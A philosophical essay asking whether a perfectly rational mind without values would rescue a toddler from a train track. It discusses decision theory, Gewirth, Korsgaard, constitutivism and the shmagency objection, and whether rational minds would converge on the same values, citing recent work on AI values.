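Decision theory is the most exact account we have of what it takes for preferences to be consistent, so it is a natural place to look for such a principle. In the 1947 edition of *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern proved that if an agent's preferences among gambles satisfy a few axioms, one can assign a number, its utility, to each outcome so that the agent always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. Most textbooks give four axioms. A mind that ranks every outcome equal satisfies all of them, where L, M and N are any three gambles:

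| Axiom | What it requires | When everything ranks equal |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | Of any two gambles, the mind ranks at least one as high as the other | It ranks each as high as the other |
| Transitivity | If L ranks at least as high as M, and M at least as high as N, then L ranks at least as high as N | L ranks at least as high as N anyway |
| Continuity | If the mind prefers L to M and M to N, some mixture of L and N is exactly as good as M | The mind never prefers one gamble to another, so the case never arises |
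| Independence | Mixing L and M with the same share of N leaves their order unchanged | The two mixtures tie, as L and M did |

The utility function for this mind gives every outcome the same number, *c*. If a gamble leads to its various outcomes with probabilities *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on, its expected utility is

EU = *p*₁ × *c* + *p*₂ × *c* + … = *c* × (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + …) = *c*

because the probabilities add up to 1. Every gamble therefore scores *c*. The theorem lets us change the scale of utility, as we might switch from Celsius to Fahrenheit, but no change of scale turns a constant into a function that puts the toddler's life above its death.

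The rule "choose an action with the highest expected utility" then permits every action. The mind's choice depends on how it breaks ties. If it takes the first action in alphabetical order, it will leave the toddler when "leave" comes first on its list, but adding "assist" to the list would make it rescue the toddler. It would care no more about the child in one case than in the other.

Decision theorists often defend the axioms by showing how an agent that breaks them can lose money. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A will pay a little for each swap and end up with what she started with, but less money. A swindler could take everything the indifferent mind owns, but the mind would not regard this as a loss, so it has no reason to change. The statistician Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory infers an agent's probabilities and utilities from its choices, did have to assume that the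 agent prefers something to something else, because an observer can't infer what an indifferent agent believes from its choices. That is a problem for anyone studying the agent, but it doesn't make the agent irrational.

Some people would say that a mind without values doesn't rank things at all, not even as equal, and so would break the completeness axiom. Robert Aumann, who developed a version of utility theory without that axiom in 1962, doubted that rationality requires completeness. Even if it does, the mind can meet the requirement by ranking everything equal.

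### Gewirth's argument from having a purpose

Kantians can accept all of this and say that consistency among preferences was never the whole of practical reason. On their view, a mind that acts has taken on commitments that don't appear in the axioms. Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, made the most explicit attempt to prove it, in *Reason and Morality* (1978). He starts with anyone who does anything on purpose, such as a woman walking to a shop for bread, and asks what she must accept on pain of contradicting herself. In outline, she has to say:

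1. I am doing this for a purpose.
2. My purpose is good, at least in the sense that I think it worth pursuing.
3. I couldn't pursue this purpose, or any other, without some freedom and well-being, so these are goods that I need whatever I want.
4. I must have freedom and well-being.
5. I have a right to freedom and well-being, so other people ought at least not to interfere with them.
6. I have this right because I am an agent with purposes.
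7. Every agent with purposes has the same right.
8. I ought to respect other agents' freedom and well-being as well as my own.

Gewirth claims only that she can't consistently deny the last line while she acts, not that her purpose really is good or that anybody has rights. He thought that the duty in that line included rescuing people when the rescuer can do so without sacrificing anything comparable. He also thought that children have the same rights as adults to the extent that they have developed an adult's abilities. If he is right, a woman who walks past the toddler on her way to buy bread contradicts herself.

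Gewirth defended step 6 by supposing that the agent claims the right on narrower grounds, such as being clever. She would then have to admit that she would have no right to her freedom if she were stupid. But she would still need freedom to do anything at all, so her original reason for claiming the right would still apply. Step 7 follows by ordinary logic, since if being an agent is enough to give one person the right, it is enough to give it to every agent.

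Most critics attack step 5. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is different from having a right to it. If the woman claims a right as an agent, she has to grant the same right to every other agent. If she says only that she needs her freedom, she has to grant only that they need theirs. Similarly, a chess player needs to keep her own king safe and knows that her opponent needs the same, but she doesn't conclude that she ought to protect her opponent's king.

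Gewirth answered that someone who thinks she *must* have her freedom can't also accept that other people may take it away. Deryck Beyleveld defended the whole argument, including this answer, in a 1991 book. But "must" in step 4 means only that the person can't achieve her purposes without freedom. She will resist anyone who tries to take it, but a chess player also resists every attack on her king without thinking that her opponent is doing anything wrong.

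The argument fails for the perfect reasoner much earlier, at step 1, because the reasoner isn't doing anything for a purpose. It therefore has no purpose to call good and doesn't need freedom to pursue one.

### Korsgaard's argument from stepping back

Korsgaard's argument, in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), starts from reflection. A dog that wants to chase a cat chases it, but a human being can notice an impulse, step back from it and ask whether to act on it. From there, the argument goes roughly as follows:

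1. Someone who steps back from her impulses needs a reason before she can act on one.
2. What she counts as a reason depends on how she thinks of herself, for instance as somebody's mother or as a nurse. Korsgaard calls these self-descriptions practical identities.
3. She could give up almost any one of her identities, but if she had none, she would have no reasons for doing anything.
4. So she has a reason to keep some identity or other. This reason comes from her being a creature that needs reasons in order to act, which is what Korsgaard means by her humanity.
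5. If she values anything at all, then, she must value her own humanity.
6. Reasons are public. They can't be reasons for one person alone, so she must value the humanity of other people too.

Suppose a nurse sees a reason to work a night shift. It is a reason for her because she is a nurse, and being a nurse matters to her because she has made it part of who she is. Korsgaard thinks that if the nurse asks why that choice should count for anything, she will have to treat her own power to choose as valuable, since nothing else made the job matter to her.

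There is already room to doubt this. The nurse couldn't value her work without oxygen either, but that doesn't commit her to valuing oxygen for its own sake. Korsgaard would answer that oxygen only keeps the nurse alive, whereas her humanity makes the job worth doing. The difference is real if things get their value from being chosen, but anyone who thinks nursing is worth doing because it helps the sick will trace its value to the patients.

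G. A. Cohen, whose comments appear in the same book, pointed out that a Mafioso also has a practical identity. He lives by a code of strength and honour, and when he is tempted to spare someone, he may reflect on who he is and go through with the killing. Korsgaard needs the last two steps to rule this out.

Step 6 moves from "my humanity matters" to "yours gives me reasons", and it is the step critics have challenged most strongly. Korsgaard supports it with Ludwig Wittgenstein's argument that nobody could have a language that only she could possibly understand. Korsgaard thinks that reasons, like meanings, can't be private in this way. Suppose a stranger is tormenting you, and you ask how he would like it if someone did that to him. If he hears this as speech and not as mere noise, she says, he can't carry on as before. He knows that in your place he would object and expect his objection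 to give the other person a reason to stop, so he has to admit that your objection gives him a reason to stop.

A person can understand a reason without sharing it. If I see a hungry man looking at my sandwich, I know why he has a reason to eat it and could explain that reason to a third person, so his reason is public in Wittgenstein's sense. It doesn't follow that I have a reason to give him the sandwich. Perhaps I do, because hunger is bad whoever feels it, but that would be a further claim about hunger, and how language works doesn't establish it. Sharon Street's coherent Caligula, an imagined emperor who loves torture and reasons without error, could understand his victims' reasons perfectly without sharing them.

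Korsgaard's conclusion at step 5 is also conditional, because it applies only to someone who values something. The perfect reasoner values nothing and has no impulses to step back from, so the question that starts her argument never comes up for it.

### Why be an agent?

Korsgaard's approach is a form of constitutivism, the view that certain norms bind every agent because following them is part of what it is to act. Constitutivists often compare agency to chess. A bishop may move only diagonally, and someone who moves it in any direction she likes isn't playing chess at all, even badly. If acting has rules of this kind, they bind every agent, whatever that agent wants.

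The comparison also suggests an objection, which has shaped most of the debate since 2006. The rules of chess give you a reason to move your bishop diagonally only if you have some reason to play chess. Enoch (2006), in *Agency, shmagency*, asks why the same isn't true of agency. Suppose Korsgaard has proved that nobody can act without aiming to make herself into a unified agent. Enoch imagines someone who replies, "Classify my bodily movements and indeed me as you like." If action requires that aim, this character is content not to act and to be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks the aim. A constitutivist would have to offer the shmagent a reason to be an agent, and the rules of agency can't supply one.

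The standards that make something good of its kind are different from reasons for action. In the encyclopedia entry *Constitutivism, Moral*, Ferrero points out that knowing a knife is a good one doesn't tell us what to do about it. If someone is using it as a weapon, we may have excellent reason to destroy it, even if it is a perfect knife.

The fullest reply to Enoch is nevertheless Luca Ferrero's *Constitutivism and the Inescapability of Agency* (2009), which argues that agency differs from chess in two ways. First, people exercise agency in everything they do on purpose, including playing chess, nursing and walking out of a chess game. Second, you can stop playing chess to consider whether chess is worth playing, but you can't stop being an agent to consider whether agency is worthwhile, because considering it means weighing reasons for doing something, which is what agents do. Someone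 who wonders whether to take a sleeping pill is thinking about suspending her agency for the night, but she exercises that agency when she weighs the pros and cons and, if she decides to take the pill, when she finds and swallows it.

Ferrero thinks that the character Enoch imagines undermines itself. If it is taking part in the argument, asking for reasons and assessing the answers, it is already an agent. Otherwise, the sounds it makes are no more a challenge than those of a parrot reciting the speech.

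Enoch anticipated this and offered a second character, who admits that it can't leave the game but says that it plays under protest, without adopting the aims of agency. Similarly, a woman forced at gunpoint to play chess might make every move a strong player would make without caring whether she wins. Ferrero replies that she is only pretending to play, and that pretending is something she does on purpose, so anyone who pretended to be an agent would have to be one.

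This argument is convincing about anyone who argues back. But Ferrero admits that it disarms one kind of sceptic without proving him wrong, and that it doesn't guarantee that agents have a reason to be agents. Agents who ask whether they have such a reason must use the standards of agency to find the answer, and the answer might be no. He also leaves aside whether any moral norms follow from what agency is.

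Paakkunainen (2018), in *Doing Away with the "Shmagency" Objection to Constitutivism*, argues that constitutivists don't need to show that we have a reason to be agents, because the nature of agency could give agents reasons to do things even if they had no further reason to be agents. This seems plausible, since a mother can have duties to her child even if she had no good reason to become a mother.

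### Constitutivism in recent work

Even if people can't escape being agents, it isn't obvious why this should give the norms of agency any authority. People can't escape having a location either, and nobody thinks that they ought to have one. In *Constitutivism's plight*, Leffler (2024) tests whether four kinds of inescapability can explain what he takes to be the features of a norm with real force. For example, such a norm applies to a person whatever she desires, and she is open to criticism if she fails to live up to it. Only one kind, which he calls plight inescapability, appears to explain all the features, but it leads to relativism. Leffler leaves constitutivists to choose between accepting the relativism and giving up the explanation. Relativism would be a serious problem for anyone who had hoped that reason would lead every mind to the same morality.

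Louise Hanson (2025), in *How to Be an Epistemic Constitutivist (Without Being a Moral Constitutivist)*, doubts that moral norms are of the right type to be constitutive. She distinguishes two ways of escaping a norm. A guest who wears flip-flops to a formal dinner breaks a rule of etiquette, but she may say that etiquette doesn't matter. A chess player who ought to move her queen, but leaves the game for good to take a phone call, hasn't broken any norm of chess, because the norm applied to her only while she was playing. Hanson takes this second kind of escape to be a hallmark of constitutive norms.

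She finds it in the norms for forming beliefs. Suppose you are standing by a door at a convention centre and notice that everyone who comes out has a dog. You have good evidence that the next person will have one too, but if you don't care, you make no mistake by not forming that belief. If you were curious and still didn't form it, you would be making a mistake. Believing a contradiction, by contrast, is always a mistake.

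Hanson concludes that constitutivism suits norms of belief better than moral norms. The toddler example shows why this is plausible. A bystander who loses interest in dogs no longer has to form beliefs about them, but still ought to pull the toddler off the track even after losing interest in the toddler. Hanson thinks this helps Enoch only a little, since she argues that his objection fails for belief and is much weaker for morality.

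Even if the norms of agency had full authority, it would still be unclear how much morality could be derived from them. According to Samuel (2023), in *Toward a Post-Kantian Constructivism*, philosophers generally think that attempts to derive morality from an uncontroversially thin idea of agency have failed. Samuel thinks Kantians should not have attempted this and should instead explain the grip that norms have on us, but agrees that agency alone doesn't yield determinate norms.

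A richer idea of agency would yield more values, and some constitutivists start from the nature of specifically human agency. They risk mistaking familiar features of human agents for essential ones. Paakkunainen (2026), in *Disability and Nature-First Constitutivism*, argues that common prejudices about disability distort judgments about which capacities make a human agent excellent or defective, and make it hard even to consider that some disabled ways of acting might be compatible with excellence. Her argument challenges our ability to know the standards of human agency, but it doesn't show that there are none. It does give us reason to be careful about claims that any agent must be a certain way, particularly when they are applied to a kind of mind nobody has encountered.

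Constitutivists often say that people always act with some good in view, but a man may smash a plate without seeing anything good about it. Fix (2026), in *Exceptional Exercises of Constitutive Capacities*, answers such counterexamples by interpreting the constitutivist claim as being about the nature of a capacity. On this reading, cases like the smashed plate are possible, and they seem odd because they are not paradigmatic uses of the capacity. A single strange agent is then less of a threat to constitutivism. But this defence may not apply to the perfect reasoner, who may lack the capacity altogether rather than use it in an unusual way, as the man with the plate does.

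### A mind with nothing to do

Ferrero defines an agent as someone who can shape her conduct in response to reasons for action, and who can ask for and give such reasons. The perfect reasoner can calculate when the train will reach the toddler, but that doesn't mean it has any conduct to shape. Ferrero accepts that there could be beings who are wholly indifferent to the standards of agency. He mentions the philosopher Galen Strawson's weather-watchers, imaginary creatures who sit rooted to the ground and take a keen interest in the weather but can't do anything at all. The perfect reasoner is like these creatures, but without their interest in the weather.

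Ferrero says that such beings pose no threat to constitutivism because they can't raise objections to it. That answers Enoch, whose character was supposed to be objecting, but it doesn't show that a mind without values would come to agree with us. The perfect reasoner needn't dispute anything that Korsgaard or Gewirth says. It could even work out that every agent is committed to respecting every other agent, if that is true, and still have no plans of its own for this conclusion to affect.

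The mind might be able to talk. If we asked whether it had found a reason to help the toddler and it said no, Ferrero could reply that answering a question is something one does on purpose, so the mind is an agent after all. Perhaps it is, if it was trying to tell us the truth and its words weren't just an automatic output. But then it has at least one aim, so it isn't the mind we started with. That aim also brings few norms. A mind that aims only to answer truthfully ought not to say that the track is clear when the toddler is on it.

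We could give the mind some other end, such as counting the raindrops that land on the railway track. Gewirth's first four steps would apply to it with a little adjustment. It would need a working rain gauge and to be left alone, and it would have to regard both as necessary to everything it wanted. It could see that the toddler needs certain things just as badly, beginning with somebody to lift the child off the track. It could understand all this and go on counting, unless one of the disputed steps is sound.

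## Would rational minds with different values come to agree?

A raindrop counter that leaves the toddler on the track may not have thought for long enough. People's values change as they learn things and argue with one another, so perhaps minds with very different values would arrive at the same ones if they had all the facts and unlimited time to reflect. Philosophers call this agreement convergence. It is a more modest hope than Korsgaard's or Gewirth's, because reason would only have to bring together minds that already care about something, rather than create values in a mind that had none.

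### Smith's prediction

The philosopher Michael Smith made a bold prediction in *The Moral Problem* (1994) that fully rational agents would converge in their desires. He held that what a person has reason to do is what she would want herself to do if she were fully rational. According to *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* (Sobel, 1999), Smith's fully rational agent has no false beliefs, has all the relevant true ones and deliberates correctly. She isn't depressed or apathetic, and she wants her desires to be coherent and justified. None of these conditions mentions other people's welfare, so Smith's prediction isn't true merely by definition.

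Smith claimed that there are reasons for action only if all fully rational agents would converge in their desires, and that we can have some confidence that they would. By "all" he meant every possible agent. In *Rethinking the Moral Problem*, Smith (2024) explains why by imagining a population whose only desire is for the world to contain as much pleasure as possible. Its members agree only by accident, because a different population might have agreed on something else.

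Rational agents can converge, in Smith's sense, without liking the same drinks. Smith prefers beer to wine, but he agrees that if he preferred wine, he would have a reason to visit the local wine bar, so he treats the preference as part of his circumstances. Sobel replies that this works only for tastes, and borrows an example from Allan Gibbard, who disliked spinach but was willing to eat it if he ever came to like it. Gibbard also opposed cruelty, and he didn't want to be cruel even if he came to want to be. To converge, rational agents would therefore have to agree about which of their preferences are mere tastes and share all the rest, including personal ideals that have little to do with morality, such as some people's wish to dress fashionably even if they stop caring how they look.

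As evidence, Smith pointed out that moral arguments often win people over. He thought the best explanation was that people were converging on moral truths that are far from obvious. Sobel answers that many of these arguments contained mistakes of fact or logic, or were aimed at people badly placed to object. Others succeeded because the speaker was persuasive or because everyone involved had grown up with the same moral vocabulary. To support a prediction about all possible agents, Smith would need cases in which facts and logic led radically different cultures to agree.

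Sobel also denies that reasons depend on convergence. If they did, a woman who learned that other rational agents wanted different things would have no reason to avoid pain, or to choose an ice cream she likes over one that disgusts her. This seems a decisive objection to the claim as Smith first put it. Lenman makes a similar point about morality in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, named after the murderous aliens in the television series *Doctor Who*. He argues that people can be morally committed without expecting every rational agent to share their commitments, and a bystander can indeed pull the toddler off the track without first finding out what a Dalek would want after unlimited reflection.

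### Parfit's conditions

Derek Parfit made his prediction about beliefs, not desires. In *On What Matters* (2011), he claimed that people would have similar normative beliefs, meaning beliefs about what matters and what there is reason to do, if everyone

- knew all the relevant non-normative facts,
- used the same normative concepts,
- understood the relevant arguments and reflected on them carefully, and
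- was free from distorting influences.

Parfit thought that people recognise moral truths by intuition, and that this would be hard to believe if they would still disagree deeply under such conditions. In 1984 he had attributed present disagreement partly to ethics being a young subject. He thought that belief in gods had held back moral reasoning, and that it was too early to say whether people would come to agree in ethics as they do in mathematics. Smith largely agreed. But Sobel notes that if religion has distorted moral thinking, past agreements that depended on religion are not evidence for convergence either.

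Parfit's prediction depends heavily on his conditions about concepts and distorting influences. If the Pebblesorters' word for what one should do doesn't mean what the human word means, they don't use the same concepts, so their disagreement doesn't count against it. Self-interest and drunkenness are obvious distorting influences. But if we call someone's enjoyment of the thought of other people's pain a distortion because it leads him to the wrong moral beliefs, then no disagreement could refute the prediction, because we could always blame it on a distortion.

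Smith ran into the same difficulty with Gilbert Harman's successful criminal, who thinks he has reason to get rich no matter how much it harms other people. Smith accused the criminal of intellectual arrogance for keeping this opinion when nearly everyone else rejects it. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* argues that this answer is inadequate, and Smith has since given it up, saying he never managed to explain what arrogance is without assuming which desires ideal reasoners would end up with.

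Smith illustrates the problem with two imaginary philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, thinly disguised versions of Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Both are excellent at philosophy. Each considers the other's premises, rejects them for what he regards as good reasons, and makes his own beliefs and desires coherent. Shinger ends up a utilitarian who wants the world to contain as much welfare as possible, while Shcanlon wants people to live by principles that nobody could reasonably reject. One of them may have started from a bad premise, but Smith can't say which without already knowing what is desirable, and he had hoped to learn what is desirable from their convergence. He now calls his 1994 attempt to show that anything is desirable a failure.

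### An observer who is otherwise normal

We could try to avoid the quarrel between Singer and Scanlon by describing a single ideal judge. Firth (1951), in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer*, proposed that to call an act right is to say that any ideal observer would react to it in a certain way, such as by approving of it. The observer knows all the non-moral facts and can imagine them all vividly. He is also disinterested, dispassionate, consistent and otherwise normal. Firth couldn't add that the observer knows what is right, because that would make his definition circular.

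Firth used "disinterested" to mean having no interests tied to particular individuals, such as a father's interest in his own daughter, and "dispassionate" to mean free from emotions like jealousy and personal hatred. Richard Brandt, a philosopher who had studied the ethics of the Hopi people, objected in 1955 that two observers could have every trait on Firth's list and still react differently to the same act. If one approved of it and the other condemned it, then "any ideal observer would approve" and "any ideal observer would condemn" would both be false, so on Firth's definition the act would be neither right nor wrong.

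Firth could try to answer Brandt by appealing to the words "otherwise normal". If a normal observer has ordinary human sympathies, then two of them will probably agree about the toddler. But then they agree partly because they are like us. An ideal observer could just as well be an otherwise normal Pebblesorter. He knows every fact and can imagine the toddler's terror exactly. He is disinterested, so he doesn't favour his own heap over anyone else's, but he still loves prime heaps in general, since that love isn't tied to any individual. He would approve of leaving the toddler on the track if the rescue would scatter a heap of seven.

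Dropping "otherwise normal" from the list doesn't help either. None of the remaining traits requires the observer to approve or disapprove of anything, so he might be no different from the perfect reasoner without final values. Firth may have been right about what people mean by "right". But his observer can't show that minds without human feelings would agree with us, because the observer's verdicts come from his own human feelings.

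### Caligula and the man who ignores Tuesdays

Defenders of convergence have to say what is wrong with the coherent Caligula, whom Gibbard imagined in a 1999 essay on Korsgaard. This Caligula's only aim is to make other people suffer as much as possible, and he pursues it with perfect consistency. He knows that torture hurts, and he chooses it for that reason.

Decision theory does not rule out an agent who wants as much suffering as possible. Suppose a utilitarian, who wants as little suffering as possible, has preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms. An agent with the reverse ranking, who prefers lottery M to lottery L whenever she prefers L to M, satisfies them too, and his utility function is the negative of hers. The two agents are equally consistent, although they have opposite aims.

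Parfit's own example, from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), looks more like a failure of reason. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he doesn't care about any that will happen on a Tuesday. He will choose agony next Tuesday over a much milder pain on Wednesday. He doesn't believe that pain on Tuesdays hurts less, or that somebody else will feel it. When Tuesday arrives, he minds the pain as much as anyone would. The man makes no mistake about the facts, but Parfit thought he was plainly irrational.

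Sharon Street defended such characters in a 2009 paper, "In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference", and called them ideally coherent eccentrics. On her view, a person's reasons depend on that person's own judgments about reasons. Sankaran (2014) explains in *Two Essays on Constructivism* that we test one of these judgments by asking whether it follows from all the person's other normative judgments, together with the facts. People can therefore be wrong about their reasons. A woman who thinks she has conclusive reason to reach Paris by noon has a reason to catch the early train, even if she doesn't know that the later one will be late. But Caligula's judgments all support one another, so on Street's view he does have reason to torture people.

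Street thinks the Tuesday man seems less clearly irrational when we imagine him in detail, which she does in two ways. In the first, which is close to Parfit's own description, his preferences change at midnight. On Monday he arranges the agony, and on Tuesday he desperately tries to cancel it. He resembles two people fighting over one body, and it isn't obvious that either is reasoning badly. In the second, he is indifferent to Tuesday pain even while he feels it. Street calls this man Indy and compares him to a Buddhist monk who stays calm on hot coals. Indy feels the pain but doesn't suffer from it in the usual way, so his willingness to schedule pain for Tuesdays makes sense.

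In *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), Richard Chappell objects that Indy is not really indifferent to Tuesdays. If someone locked Indy in a dungeon without a calendar, he might notice that he had stopped minding pain and infer that it must be Tuesday. He cares about how the pain feels, which happens to be different on Tuesdays. Chappell proposes a third reading, in which the man's experience works the same way all week and his preferences refer to Tuesday itself. If he wrongly believed that it was Wednesday, Tuesday's pain would be as agonising as any other.

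Chappell then offers Indy a choice. A machine will either make him believe on Tuesday that it is Wednesday and then cause him intense suffering, or wait until Wednesday and cause him moderate suffering. If Indy chooses Wednesday, he was never indifferent to suffering on Tuesdays. If he chooses Tuesday, he accepts intense suffering to avoid moderate suffering, and he no longer looks reasonable.

This seems right about Indy, and it shows that Street's calm sufferer is the wrong test case. But Chappell ends with the intuition that the purely Tuesday-indifferent man is irrational, and Street can agree that the man is very strange while denying that he contradicts himself. A defender of convergence might do better to say that the man's preferences are arbitrary. Smith holds that desires are open to criticism when they are not general enough or don't fit into a unified set, and a desire that makes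 an exception for one day of the week lacks generality. But Caligula passes this test. His single aim covers everyone else on every day, and his desires are more unified than those of most decent people, who have to balance honesty against kindness and their own children against strangers.

### Smith's second attempt

Smith now answers people like Caligula by starting from what an agent is, much as Korsgaard does, instead of relying on people arguing from the moral beliefs they already hold. On his view, a good agent is good at getting what it wants by acting on what it knows, just as a good parasite gets plenty of nourishment from its host. He argues that the best possible agents would robustly do what they have most reason to do, meaning that they would still do it if things had gone somewhat differently.

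If an agent's reasons depend only on the desires he happens to have, even an ideal agent can easily fail to satisfy those desires. What he does today may prevent him from getting what he will want next year, and other people may get in his way. Smith thinks ideal agents would succeed more reliably if they all also wanted every agent to have the abilities needed to learn about the world and satisfy its desires, and wanted not to interfere with anyone's use of those abilities. He concludes that these two desires are part of what makes an agent ideal. All possible ideal agents would then share them, and anyone who lacked them would be open to criticism. Smith counts infants as agents, so an ideal agent would want someone to get the toddler off the track.

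Caligula can ask why this argument should matter to him. Other people's restraint would help him, but his own would defeat his only aim, which is to make them suffer. Smith's argument compares whole worlds of ideal agents, in which each agent's restraint protects the others, and Caligula doesn't live in one. Smith would answer that Caligula's reasons depend on what an ideal version of him would want, and that this version wouldn't want to torture anyone. But this answer assumes that we should prefer a theory of reasons if its ideal agents succeed more robustly. A Humean can reply that reasons may be fragile, and that a theory doesn't become true because its ideal agents would fare better. Smith defers the argument that his conception of an ideal agent is the best one.

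### Two ways reflection could work

A small model helps to show what the two sides disagree about. (It is an illustration added here, and none of these philosophers proposed it.) Let *x* be the weight a mind gives to strangers' pain. At 0 it ignores their pain, and at 1 it cares as much about their pain as about its own. Each round of reflection replaces *x* with a new value, *x*′. Here are two rules for getting from one to the other:

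*x*′ = *x*²(3 − 2*x*)

*x*′ = (*x* + 1)/2

The table follows two minds, one starting at 0.6 and one at 0.4, under each rule.

| Rounds of reflection | *x*²(3 − 2*x*), from 0.6 | *x*²(3 − 2*x*), from 0.4 | (*x* + 1)/2, from 0.6 | (*x* + 1)/2, from 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.600 | 0.400 | 0.600 | 0.400 |
| 1 | 0.648 | 0.352 | 0.800 | 0.700 |
| 2 | 0.716 | 0.284 | 0.900 | 0.850 |
| 4 | 0.899 | 0.101 | 0.975 | 0.963 |
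| 6 | 0.998 | 0.002 | 0.994 | 0.991 |

Under *x*²(3 − 2*x*), reflection exaggerates a mind's existing leaning. A mind at exactly 0, 0.5 or 1 stays there, but each round multiplies the distance from 0.5 of a mind near that point by about 1.5. The two minds started 0.2 apart, and repeated reflection moves them to opposite ends of the scale. Real reflection could work like this if a mind settled every conflict among its judgments in favour of the side that already had more of them.

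The rule (*x* + 1)/2 halves the distance to 1 every round, since 1 − *x*′ = (1 − *x*)/2. A mind that starts at 0 passes 0.99 after seven rounds. We might place Caligula at −1, but even he reaches 0 after one round and then approaches 1 in the same way.

Minds that start at 0.6 and 0.7 both end up at 1 under either rule, so their agreement doesn't show which rule they follow. This is why Sobel wanted cases of agreement between radically different cultures. People who argue with one another may all have started on the same side of 0.5, so we would need to watch a mind that started on the other side to find out which rule is right.

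The rule that makes all minds converge contains the number 1. Anyone who thinks reflection works like this has to explain what corresponds to that number in a real mind. A moral realist could say that the moral truth does, provided that minds can detect it, and Smith could say that the nature of agency does. The other rule isn't neutral either, because it assumes that a mind can assess its values only by using values it already has. Reflection may also follow different rules in different minds, in which case even two minds that both started at 0.6 could diverge.

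### Why agreement might not last

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), published by the research organisation Forethought, Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill argue that even human beings probably won't converge. They ask whether most people with power would come to agree on an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to pursue it *de dicto*, meaning they would pursue whatever turns out to be good. They call this widespread, accurate and motivational convergence. All three parts matter because people could agree on something false, or agree on the truth and ignore it.

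People already seem to agree on a great deal, including the value of health and wealth. Moorhouse and MacAskill argue that people can agree on these without sharing final values, because health and wealth are useful for almost any purpose. Someone who thinks that only pleasure matters and someone who thinks that only satisfied preferences matter will both want to cure malaria. With much better technology, the first might want to turn people into something close to undifferentiated bliss. The second would regard that as a disaster because there would be hardly any preferences left to satisfy.

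Some present agreement also comes from pressure to conform. The Mormon Church practised polygamy until the US government pressed it to stop, and in 1890 its president reported a revelation against plural marriage. Most Mormons now disapprove of polygamy. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, so their present agreement is no reason to expect that they would agree after much more of it. Two people who set out from the same spot must still be close together after each has walked ten metres, but they could be far apart after a hundred miles.

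Moorhouse and MacAskill consider whether superintelligent advisers could bring people to agree. Such advisers could clear up factual disputes and point out bad reasoning, which would probably remove some moral disagreement. But people may not want to follow their advice. Suppose it is your partner's birthday, and you suspect that after years of ethical reflection you could no longer justify giving your partner's interests any special weight. You would probably still buy a present.

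In their main argument, they consider each metaethical view in turn. If moral realism is true, they think convergence is more likely, but also that the correct morality would probably seem weird or even alien to most people. If moral beliefs motivate people, people may avoid learning the truth, as some avoid lectures about how much they should give to charity. If moral beliefs don't motivate people, they may learn the truth and carry on as before.

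If moral realism is false, there is no single truth for people to find, and ethics leaves too many questions open for them to reach the same answers independently. Two people who both become classical utilitarians, and so want as much happiness as possible, still have to agree on which experiences are best, including kinds no human has ever had, and on which sorts of brain produce them most efficiently. Methods of reflection also leave questions open, such as how much weight to give intuitions versus simplicity, and how far to let reflection take you from your starting views.

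This argument is persuasive about the details of an ideal future, which matter to Moorhouse and MacAskill because they think small differences in values could prevent us from achieving most of what is possible. But it is less relevant to the toddler. Singer and Scanlon disagree about the foundations of ethics, yet both would run to the track to save the child. Two minds could disagree forever about the best possible experience while agreeing that a child shouldn't die under a train. To doubt even that much agreement, we need examples like Caligula or the Pebblesorters, whose values differ from ours in more than the details.

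### Is convergence an optional axiom?

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome quilt* (2025), Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues think that much work on AI safety assumes that rational agents who kept talking under ideal conditions would eventually agree on a single ethics. They call this assumption the Axiom of Rational Convergence. They consider it optional and doubtful, and compare it to Euclid's axiom about parallel lines. Euclid's axiom gives the geometry of a flat plane, but replacing it gives other geometries that are just as consistent, such as that of a sphere. They suspect that one can likewise drop convergence and keep the rest of ethics and AI safety.

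The comparison with geometry is a good one, but ethics lacks an equivalent proof. Mathematicians established that Euclid's parallel axiom was independent of the others by describing surfaces on which it fails and the others hold. The closest case in ethics is an ideally coherent eccentric, such as a Caligula who breaks no rule of reason. If such a person is possible, the rules of reason don't imply that rational minds will converge. Leibo and colleagues don't try to prove that he is possible. They appeal to the many disagreements that persist despite education, information and time to think. These disagreements are some evidence against convergence, though nobody has yet reasoned in anything close to ideal conditions.

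They also name Yudkowsky as a source of the axiom, because he proposed in 2004 that a machine should act on what humanity would want if people knew more and thought faster. This attribution fits poorly with his 2008 argument that minds in general would not converge. Even in 2004, he wanted the machine to act on people's wishes only where those wishes converged, which allows that some might not.

Leibo and colleagues go further and don't assume convergence on any question, even questions of fact. That seems a mistake. The two observers of the barrel came to agree about the balls because more balls kept coming out, and this didn't depend on a shared culture. Leibo and colleagues have a better case about how people live together. Strangers with different destinations can drive safely through a city because they all follow the traffic laws. A losing party can accept a judge's ruling because she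 accepts the procedure, even if she thinks the ruling is wrong. People manage this without agreeing on final values, and Leibo and colleagues think AI designers should aim for the same thing.

### What cooperation can bring about

Better knowledge might still bring the values of different minds closer together, even if they never fully agree. In *Science-informed normativity*, Richard Ngo suggests asking how far values converge as people's concepts improve. He imagines an egoist who cares only about his own pleasure. Parfit argued that being the same person over time is a matter of degree, and if the egoist comes to believe this, he can no longer clearly separate himself from everyone else. Ngo thinks a reasonable egoist would then begin to care about people who are partly him, which would bring him a little closer to utilitarianism.

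Ngo admits that new concepts can also lead people who share a value to disagree. Two people who both hate coercion may come to see themselves as made up of parts with different aims. One then decides that it is wrong to bully oneself with guilt, while the other still objects only to coercing other people. Still, the egoist's case is impressive, because he changes what he cares about after learning something, without any bribe or threat.

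Ngo's other example is functional decision theory, which tells an agent to choose as though it were choosing for everyone who runs the same decision procedure. A selfish agent that follows this theory will cooperate with an exact copy of itself, because it expects the copy to do whatever it does. It may therefore behave much more like an altruist, but it cooperates to get more of what it selfishly wants, so its final values haven't changed.

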